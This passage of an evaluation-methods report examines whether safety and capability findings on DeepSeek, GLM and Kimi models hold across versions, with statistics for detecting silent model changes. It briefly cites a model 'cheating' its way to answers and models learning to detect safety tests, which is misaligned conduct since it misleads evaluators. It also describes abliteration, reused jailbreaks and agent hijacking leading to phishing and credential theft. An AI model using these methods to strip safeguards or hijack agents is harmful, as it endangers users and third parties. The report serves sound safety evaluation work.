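"Post-training only" can also describe very different amounts of work. According to figures that Stanford CRFM collected, V3's main training run took 2.66 million GPU hours and its post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2% as much. R1, including its experimental forerunner R1-Zero, took another 147,000 hours, or 5.5% of V3's main run. For V3.2, DeepSeek reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of the main run.

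Safety behaviour is especially vulnerable to changes in training because developers train it together with other abilities. For V3.2, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent work and what it calls human alignment in a single stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For general tasks, another model graded each answer against criteria written for that prompt. If DeepSeek changed those criteria or the mix of tasks, the model could refuse more or less often even if its configuration file stayed the same.

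DeepSeek released V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale on the same day with the same architecture, but it trained Speciale only on reasoning data and penalised long answers less. V3.2's training also included alignment data. A finding about V3.2's refusals may not hold for Speciale, because alignment data is the part of training most likely to affect refusals.

Very small edits to the weights can also have a large effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that removing one pattern from each model's internal activity largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing. People can make the same edit permanently in the weights, which is called abliteration. A relative change close to zero in every layer is therefore no evidence that a model still refuses what it used to.

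### What developers reported about safety testing

If developers published safety results for each version, outsiders could see at least the developer's view of what had changed. DeepSeek and Z.ai rarely published such results at release. The table covers only the documents it names, and the companies may have run other tests or published more results elsewhere.

| Release | Document | Safety test results in it |
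|---|---|---|
| R1 | Release papers and pages | None, according to Stanford CRFM; results came later in *Nature* |
| R1-0528 | Change log | None; DeepSeek claims fewer hallucinations |
| V3.1 and V3.1-Terminus | Change log | None |
| V3.2 | Change log and technical documentation | None |
| V4 preview | Change log and technical documentation | None |
| V4-Flash-0731 | Change log | None; one score for cyber ability |
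| V4-Pro-0813 | Change log, announcement and model page | None; one score for cyber ability |
| V4.1-Flash | Change log | None; three scores for cyber ability |
| Qwen3-2507 (Instruct) | Model page | None; the "alignment" scores cover instruction-following and writing |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's published results | None on safeguards or agent security, according to CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Model page | None; several scores for cyber ability |

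The cyber scores measure how well a model can find or exploit flaws. They matter for safety, but they don't show whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. CAISI noted that Z.ai hadn't reported cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so the GLM-5.3 page adds information about cyber ability but not about safeguards.

Stanford CRFM gives each disclosure about R1 a score of 0 or 1. DeepSeek earned points for listing the risks it considered and for describing a training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. It scored 0 on publishing risk evaluations at release, measuring the effect of its safety training, and naming outside evaluators. So outsiders know that DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harm, but the release documents didn't show how well that training worked.

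DeepSeek eventually published safety results for R1 in the September 2025 supplement to its *Nature* paper on the model. The supplement's safety report covers public and in-house tests, several languages and jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the company's risk controls running. Stanford CRFM cites this supplement for training details, so its remark that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations is too broad. The score of 0 still fits CRFM's rule, which requires results at the time of release.

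The delay makes the report less useful to users, because by September 2025 DeepSeek had replaced R1 in its API with R1-0528 and then V3.1. The results remain useful to anyone still running the original weights.

DeepSeek has since begun publishing short technical documents for some models, but in April 2026 its *Transparency* page listed only V3.2 and V4. In the V3.2 document, DeepSeek (2026) enters "N/A" under model dependencies but elsewhere describes the model as a modification of V3.1-Terminus. The V4 document (DeepSeek, 2026) has the same passage on training data as the V3.2 one, despite the new base models. Someone comparing the two documents would learn about the architecture but not about changes in the data.

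Companies that host a model sometimes publish information that the developer left out. On its *DeepSeek V3.2* page, Microsoft warns customers that the model is "less aligned than other models" and does worse on safety and jailbreak tests, and it recommends adding Microsoft's content filter. Several fields on the page contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information.

Unlike Z.ai and DeepSeek, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described the cyber material it left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so testers had a specific claim to check.

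### DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and August 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026. When it updated V4-Flash on 31 July, it stated that the V4-Pro API and the models in its app and on its website had not changed. It released the new V4 Pro two weeks later.

In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, a post dated 12 August, Willison (2026) reported that the model was available through the API but had no obvious announcement page. DeepSeek's log gives the date as 13 August. The time difference between China and the United States could account for the gap, so the post is weak evidence that DeepSeek switched models before announcing the change.

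In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) promoted better agent work, a choice of reasoning levels and new prices, and told users that the model names would stay the same. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported the launch the same day. TechNode noted that DeepSeek's API documentation listed the version behind "deepseek-v4-pro" as V4-Pro-0813. Anyone who read one of these would know about the switch, but a program that had called "deepseek-v4-pro" since April would simply start getting answers from a different model.

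The weights almost certainly changed, since DeepSeek published a separate set for the August version. Willison lists that set at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes, while DeepSeek had given the preview's size as 1.6 trillion parameters. The difference in parameter count may come from rounding, a different way of counting or an added part called DSpark.

DSpark can't explain the better scores. It speeds up a model by drafting several tokens ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects, and the standard form of this method leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. The scores on DeepSeek's model page, as copied by Unsloth, nevertheless differ widely:

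| Test | Preview | V4-Pro-0813 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.7 | 42.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| CyberGym | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 |

As with V4-Flash, new agent software may account for part of the gain on DeepSWE. It's much less likely to explain the five-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, run without tools. Anyone with enough storage can compare the two downloads to find out whether the weights changed.

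Whether the two versions share a base model is less certain. DeepSeek said it had only repeated the post-training for V4-Flash-0731. But it described V4-Pro-0813 as built on the preview's "model structure", which could mean the same architecture with further base training. It's more likely that DeepSeek repeated only the post-training, because it had done so with V4-Flash two weeks earlier. Until someone compares the weights, the record should list the base model as "probably the same".

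Some tables already mix scores from the two versions of V4 Pro because the versions share a name. A model page by the research firm SemiAnalysis labels the two results on Humanity's Last Exam by version, but lists a GPQA-Diamond score of 90.1 with no version label. The preview's weights were still on Hugging Face in August, so testers could run both versions and compare them.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

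A hosted model can also change without any announcement, or with one that a user misses. When DeepSeek retired V4-Flash on 10 September, it temporarily redirected requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture. It mentioned this in the log, but programs using the old name kept working.

Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 0 for its versioning protocol because the company had not explained how it retires versions or how it tells users when it does. Outsiders therefore need their own way to notice changes.

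The simplest method is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Even with the sampling temperature at 0, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, because servers group requests differently each time, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. DeepSeek reports that it built software for V4 to avoid such differences, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers from its public service. The tester should send each prompt many times on the first day to learn how much the answers normally vary.

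Detecting a change in how often a model refuses can take hundreds or thousands of requests. If the refusal rate on borderline requests rises from 10% to 20% between two releases, a tester needs about 200 independent requests for each release to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 for each release.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use whole answers instead of counting one behaviour. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the hosted service and from a reference copy, such as downloaded weights on the tester's own computer. A statistical test then estimates whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), usually written in squared form:

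MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the service, y and y′ are two from the reference copy, and E is the average over many pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where their text matches. If the service runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another, so the result is close to zero.

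To decide how far the statistic must be from zero to count as a change, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. At the usual 5% level, the tester reports a change if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. When nothing has changed, about one test in 20 will still report a change.

The best test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried had a median power of 77.4% against the changes they made, with an average of only ten answers per prompt. In a typical case, it missed the change a little less than a quarter of the time. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights.

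Repeated testing requires a stricter significance threshold. A tester who checks an unchanged service every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1% level, the chance falls to about 5%, but the tester needs more answers to catch the same changes.

A positive result on Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test doesn't show what changed, because the test can react to new weights, rounding, a watermark or different sampling settings. The choice of prompts also limits what the test can find. If a developer adds a filter that blocks only questions about pathogens, a test that asks the model to continue encyclopedia articles will probably miss it. To detect changes in safeguards, a tester has to include prompts near the limit of what the model will answer.

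Closed models such as Qwen4-Max have no downloadable reference copy, but a tester can save answers from the service on one date and compare them with answers from a later date. This can show that something changed in between, but not whether the service was running the announced model in the first place.

Token probabilities can reveal a change with fewer requests. Along with the text, some services return the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The tester records these for a fixed set of prompts and looks for shifts larger than the normal variation between runs. For example, the probability of an answer's first word may drop from 0.91 to 0.84 even though the text stays the same. This method wouldn't detect a separate filter that replaces finished answers with refusals, because the filter wouldn't affect the probabilities.

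### When silence counts as evidence

DeepSeek's log entries for new models never cover refusals or jailbreaks, so the absence of these topics from one entry is almost no evidence about that release. DeepSeek would probably have written the same entry whether or not the model's refusals had changed. The omission would mean more if a company normally reported its safety results and left them out once.

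Evidence of an undisclosed change has to come from measurements. With downloaded weights, evaluators must run the same safety test on the old and new versions in the same setup, find a difference too large to be chance, and check that the developer's documents don't mention it. Even then, the developer may not have intended the change or known about it, since training a model to do better agent work can also change what it refuses.

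CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models doesn't meet that standard, and neither does Microsoft's warning about V3.2. Both rank a model against others rather than comparing it with its own predecessor.

For a hosted service, testers can compare refusals on two dates and run the downloaded version on the same prompts as a control. If the service starts refusing more and the downloaded version doesn't, the company has changed something in the service. The change could be a filter, a system prompt or new weights, so testers should report it as a change in the service unless they can rule out the first two.

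Developers could make this work easier by stating what they did not change. On 31 July, for example, DeepSeek wrote that its update did not affect V4 Pro or the models in its app. Anyone who had saved answers from those models before that date could check this by comparing them with new ones.

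## Which capability findings held for the next version

The best evidence on whether a capability finding held comes from one tester running the same tests on both versions. CAISI did this for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and NIST listed the results together in December 2025 as background to its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Subject | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
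|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
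| MMMLU | Academic knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 |

DeepSeek's scores for fixing bugs and solving hacking puzzles more than doubled between January and August 2025. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 1.5 points, and its MMMLU score fell by half a point.

The knowledge tests left less room for improvement, since even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the American models in the comparison, scored only about 90% on MMLU-Pro. But GPT-5 scored 87.7% on MMMLU, five points more than R1, and neither DeepSeek update narrowed that gap. The main reason is probably that the updates share R1's base model, and a model learns most of its facts in the main training run. DeepSeek's extra training of the base model for V3.1 had no visible effect on these scores.

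Agent tasks depend more on skills learned in post-training, such as using tools, noticing errors and continuing after a failed attempt. R1-0528 also added function calling, so some of its gain may come from using the test's tools better rather than from knowing more about software.

GPQA falls between the two groups because its questions require both reasoning and recall. R1-0528 gained almost nine points on it. V3.1 then scored two points lower, but this isn't evidence of a decline, since CAISI later reported an error of about two points for scores on GPQA's Diamond subset.

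The science score rose again when DeepSeek changed the base model. CAISI measured V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond in spring 2026, 11 points above V3.1's GPQA score. But the 2025 and 2026 tables have no model in common, so readers can't check how much of the rise came from a change in the test setup.

### How long a judgement about R1 lasted

R1 solved only one in six Cybench puzzles, so a security team testing it in early 2025 might have judged it a poor hacking tool. By the end of May, R1-0528, which DeepSeek presented as an update of R1, could solve more than one in three. The team's judgement would have been out of date after four months.

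If the team had also judged how well R1 could answer factual questions, that finding would probably have held until at least August. Evaluators judging how dangerous a model is therefore need to specify whether their judgement depends on what the model knows or on what it can do with tools. A judgement based on knowledge can hold for as long as the developer keeps the same base model, but one based on tool use needs a new test after each round of post-training. This is only a rough guide for dangerous subjects, because MMLU-Pro and MMMLU cover general academic knowledge and a developer can add specialist material in post-training.

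CAISI's ranking stayed accurate for longer than its scores did. V3.1 still scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all three software and cyber tests, and so did Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, where V3.1 had the same score.

The findings on V3.1 may also have held for V3.2-Exp, since DeepSeek's own benchmarks showed little difference between it and V3.1-Terminus. Those benchmarks don't cover the later V3.2.

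### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, both overall and on cyber tasks.

UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

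UK AISI put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests and because a model that stalls in one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

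GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead. Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available through its API on 16 July, the day before NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 had beaten GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. On a 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

K3 was still well behind the leading American models, which reached 28.5 steps on average. It also didn't run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. A reader in late July, three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, could reasonably have concluded that leading open-weight models could do part of the work of building an exploit but couldn't finish it.

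### GLM-5.3 and the Japanese retest

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, but this training was a good reason to expect that findings about GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities would no longer hold.

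On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an ExploitBench comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. It concluded that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent at the time of testing. GLM-5.3 had been available for several weeks by then. The institute recognised that the gap might not have lasted, and published a retest with GLM-5.3 on 30 October.

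The first retest wrongly made GLM-5.3 look weaker than GLM-5.2. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, against 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The transcripts showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scored its work. The IPA's AI safety institute, which ran the tests, then changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181. The institute also reran GLM-5.2 under the same conditions.

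| Result on 41 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 3.37 | 5.22 | 8.34 |
| Tasks in which the model reached the top stage | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Tasks in which it reached the third of five stages or higher | 5 | 19 | 31 |

Testing each task only once leaves some room for chance, but not enough to explain a rise from five tasks to 31. The retest also supports Z.ai's claim that its exploitation scores more than doubled. Z.ai's own comparison was doubtful because its two scores may have come from different setups. The Japanese institute used one setup for both scores and found a gap of 31 percentage points, almost the same as Z.ai's 30.

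The institute added that the flaws used in the test were already public, so the models may have seen explanations of them in training. This is less likely to explain the gap between the two versions, because they share a base model and so had the same main training run. GLM-5.3 could still have seen more of the relevant material in post-training. The tests also ran on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the other protections of a complete browser.

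### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in their post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on 17 September. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times reported that CAISI also put the model about four months behind leading US systems.

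CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 out of 16 points, or 61%, on ExploitBench. The table shows each tester's scores on the same percentage scale.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4 | – | – | Not stated |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24 | 32 | – | Not stated |
| Z.ai, August | – | – | 54.4 | Best of three |
| CAISI, September | – | – | 61 | Best of three |
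| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 21.0 | – | 52.1 | One |

The difference between CAISI's July and September scores isn't a reliable measure of GLM-5.3's gain, because CAISI may have combined the runs differently for the two scores. But every tester's figure for GLM-5.3 is more than double every figure for GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3 scored higher whichever figures a reader trusts.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The difference of six is too small to rank the two models. The result matters more than a similar score against an ordinary model would, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April over what it could do if misused.

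It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matched the best American models of August. In the joint July test, the leading US models ran code of their choice in about half the tasks, while Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts. Either some of those models were stronger than Mythos Preview or the agencies' setup was more favourable.

On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. This is weak evidence of a gain, because two equally capable GLM versions would split four to zero about one time in eight. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 for Anthropic also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Because these were unknown, memorised write-ups can't explain the finds. However, human experts took part, and Anthropic reported no comparable sessions with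 GLM-5.2.

The Japanese institute, which doesn't compete with Z.ai as Anthropic does, found the same large gain on ExploitBench.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. The scenarios weren't identical, but the gap is wide. GLM-5.3 seems much closer to the leading American models at writing a single exploit than at completing a long attack.

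These results are about cyber ability, and GLM-5.3 may not have improved as much elsewhere. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes the model's progress as limited to a narrower set of capabilities. Z.ai reports a gain of seven points on Terminal-Bench, much smaller than its gain on ExploitBench. A finding that GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best American models at general software work may therefore still hold for GLM-5.3, but the evidence is limited.

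Readers can't assume that Kimi K3's cyber results hold for K3.1 Pro, because the missing cyber material and the heavier post-training could push K3.1 Pro's cyber ability in opposite directions.

### Whether a capability lag lasts longer than a score

A capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a later model with the same measured ability. The lag could stay about the same from one version to the next, even as scores rise, if the leading developers and those behind them improve their models at a similar pace.

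GLM-5.2's lag on cyber tasks roughly held for GLM-5.3, but its score did not. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable on these tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and estimated that GLM-5.3 also lagged by about four months. Between the two versions, GLM's ExploitBench score in the Japanese institute's tests rose from 21% to 52%.

One pair of versions can't establish a rule, and the lag was not guaranteed to hold. UK AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether later open-weight models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's count of complete exploits, about four months after Anthropic announced the American model. The lag might have grown if Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.3 so heavily on cyber tasks.

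The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. In June, a model four months behind was comparable to Opus 4.6. By August, a model four months behind was comparable to one that Anthropic had refused to release generally, and a downloaded copy of the newer model gave an attacker much more help.

Lag estimates also vary with the tests used, even for a single version. The V4 Pro figures in this table are for the April preview, not the general release in August.

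| Model | Tester and tests | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | UK AISI, simulated networks | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
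| | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber | Leading US systems | About 4 months |

CAISI estimated China's lag at eight months for V4 Pro in May and four months for GLM-5.3 in September, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The May figure covers cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, while the September figure covers only cyber, and the models come from different companies. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, V4 Pro was already only five months behind in April, so most of the apparent narrowing probably comes from the difference in subjects tested.

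DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made the gap look even smaller. In its published results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, including Opus 4.6. According to NIST, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones. CAISI estimated that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

CAISI's overall estimates of how far GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lag American models aren't strictly comparable. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 gives both models' scores on eight tests, and they are close on seven. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on hacking puzzles, where CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the test. Since GLM-5.2 came out almost two months later with similar scores, its overall lag should have been longer than V4 Pro's. CAISI instead matched it to a newer American model, which gives a lag about two months shorter.

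A change in the tests probably explains much of this. CAISI estimates the lag using item response theory, which places models and test tasks on one scale, so adding or dropping tests can move a model's position. The abstract reasoning test had a fifth of the weight in the V4 Pro estimate, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on it. CAISI left that test out of the GLM-5.2 estimate and added ExploitBench. Lags, like scores, are comparable only when they come from the same tester, subject and set of tests.

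In November 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity". Their evidence included Anthropic's and NIST's findings on GLM-5.3.

The short cyber tests support the committees, as they did before GLM-5.3 came out, when CAISI and UK AISI both put GLM-5.2 about four months behind. The results for long attacks are less clear. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on UK AISI's simulated networks, and GLM-5.3 completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's scenarios. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind overall, and the GLM-5.3 tests don't show that the overall lead has fallen below that.

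## Which safeguard and security findings held for the next version

The belief that Chinese models are easy to jailbreak dates from the first two weeks after R1's release. On 31 January 2025, researchers from the American network equipment maker Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had blocked none of 50 jailbreak prompts. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gives a failure rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

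Fifty prompts are too few to establish that R1's failure rate is exactly 100%. A model that blocked one such prompt in 20 would still fail all 50 about 8% of the time. But R1 was clearly much weaker than o1-preview on this test.

The test covered one version, which DeepSeek updated four months later. It also measured only resistance to jailbreaks, and a model that is vulnerable to them may still resist hijacking or refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

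### DeepSeek's versions in 2025

According to NIST, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

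NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", which implies that V3.1, released three months later and the most capable of the three, was less secure. If so, a company that switched from R1-0528 to V3.1 for better software work may also have got an agent that was easier to hijack. But NIST's announcement doesn't give V3.1's safety results or list the versions used in each test, so the decline is only an inference from its wording.

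R1-0528 was already at 94% on the jailbreak test, so V3.1 could have been at most six points worse. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek gave detailed harmful answers in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks, compared with 5–12% for US models. R1-0528's 94% is just below that range, so the two figures probably come from different measurements. The article also reports that in one hijacking test "DeepSeek R1" tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of trials, compared with 4% for US models. It doesn't make clear whether this was the original R1 or R1-0528.

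In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran the same test on several DeepSeek versions and found V3.1 safer than R1-0528. The test had 120 harmful requests without a jailbreak and 96 with one. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, with each mode of V3.1 listed below the model it replaced.

| Version | Plain requests | With a jailbreak |
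|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 30.8 | 66.7 |
| V3.1, reasoning off | 28.3 | 34.4 |
| R1-0528 | 30.0 | 39.6 |
| V3.1, reasoning on | 26.7 | 25.0 |

Under jailbreaks, V3.1 with reasoning off gave about half as many harmful answers as V3-0324, a drop far too large to be chance. The drop from R1-0528 to V3.1 with reasoning on was smaller, from 38 harmful answers to 24. Two equally safe models would differ by that much about one time in 30.

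The overall results for plain requests barely changed, but results on different subjects may have moved in opposite directions. With reasoning off, V3.1 answered 45% of the cybercrime requests, down from 75% for V3-0324, and 55% of the misinformation requests, up from 35%. Each subject had only 20 requests, so chance could explain both changes.

The two testers' results for R1-0528, 94% and 39.6%, are 54 points apart. The largest gap between any two DeepSeek versions in FlagEval's table is 42 points. The choice of requests, jailbreaks and scoring can therefore affect the result more than the choice of version.

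FlagEval's results also varied widely among US models. Under jailbreaks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave no harmful answers, and Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4-reasoning-plus gave them 2.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, gave them 75% of the time, more often than any of the DeepSeek versions.

### V3.2 and V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale on 1 December 2025. The two models are good evidence that refusals depend on post-training, because V3.2's post-training included alignment data and V3.2-Speciale's did not. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested both on requests involving privacy, illegal activity, misinformation, physical or psychological harm, hate and sexual content.

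| Model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

V3.2's results did not hold for Speciale, even though the two models share a name and release date. Speciale was almost five times as likely as V3.2 to comply with a jailbreak. It also answered 26% of the plain requests involving privacy, while V3.2 answered none.

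V3.2's lower rate (9.6%, against 34.4% for V3.1 in FlagEval's test) may not mean its safeguards improved, because the two benchmarks used different requests and jailbreaks. A low rate over a set of jailbreaks also doesn't rule out another jailbreak that works nearly every time. Someone had developed a jailbreak for V3.2 and shared it on social media.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety group FAR.AI tried that jailbreak unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it succeeded every time. When asked plainly, V4 Pro refused all of their requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three attacks, including the old one, succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it wasn't just agreeing to help and then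 giving useless answers.

This result is the strongest evidence here that a safety weakness carried over from one DeepSeek version to the next, because both versions were tested with the same attack. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro's base model from scratch, so a jailbreak can keep working even when two versions don't share a base model. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, and the hosted service didn't stop the attack either.

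The jailbreak results were published in May 2026, so the model tested was the preview. Someone would have to try the jailbreak again on DeepSeek's August release to know whether it still works. CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, as published by NIST, doesn't answer that question because it covers only the preview's capability and cost.

A tester learns more when an old attack succeeds against a new version than when it fails. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

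Attacks developed against an old version may therefore fail against a more robust new one, even though new attacks would succeed. A tester who reruns only the old attacks would overestimate the improvement. The contest covered hijacking, so the pattern may be weaker for jailbreaks, but the same caution applies because nobody has yet had time to design attacks for a model that has just come out.

### Differences between Chinese models

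Some Chinese models of the same generation didn't share V4 Pro's weakness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tried a three-year-old public jailbreak on three Chinese models. It worked on V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

The Next Web doesn't give success rates, so it isn't clear how often the attack worked on V4 Pro. A model's resistance to the attack is also only weak evidence of good safeguards, since developers had three years to train against it. Still, the result is a reason not to apply DeepSeek's jailbreak results to Qwen or Kimi.

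China's own testers have also found differences between models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes safety and security ratings that CAICT released for 15 models in July 2025. Two of the models were from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen line and four from Z.ai's GLM line. CAICT put one model in its best category, "controllable risk", and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

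CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so readers can't tell which version got which rating. But the totals show that at least one of the three families had mixed ratings. If each family had a single rating, the nine Qwen models would have to fill the medium category, and no other category would have room for all four GLM models.

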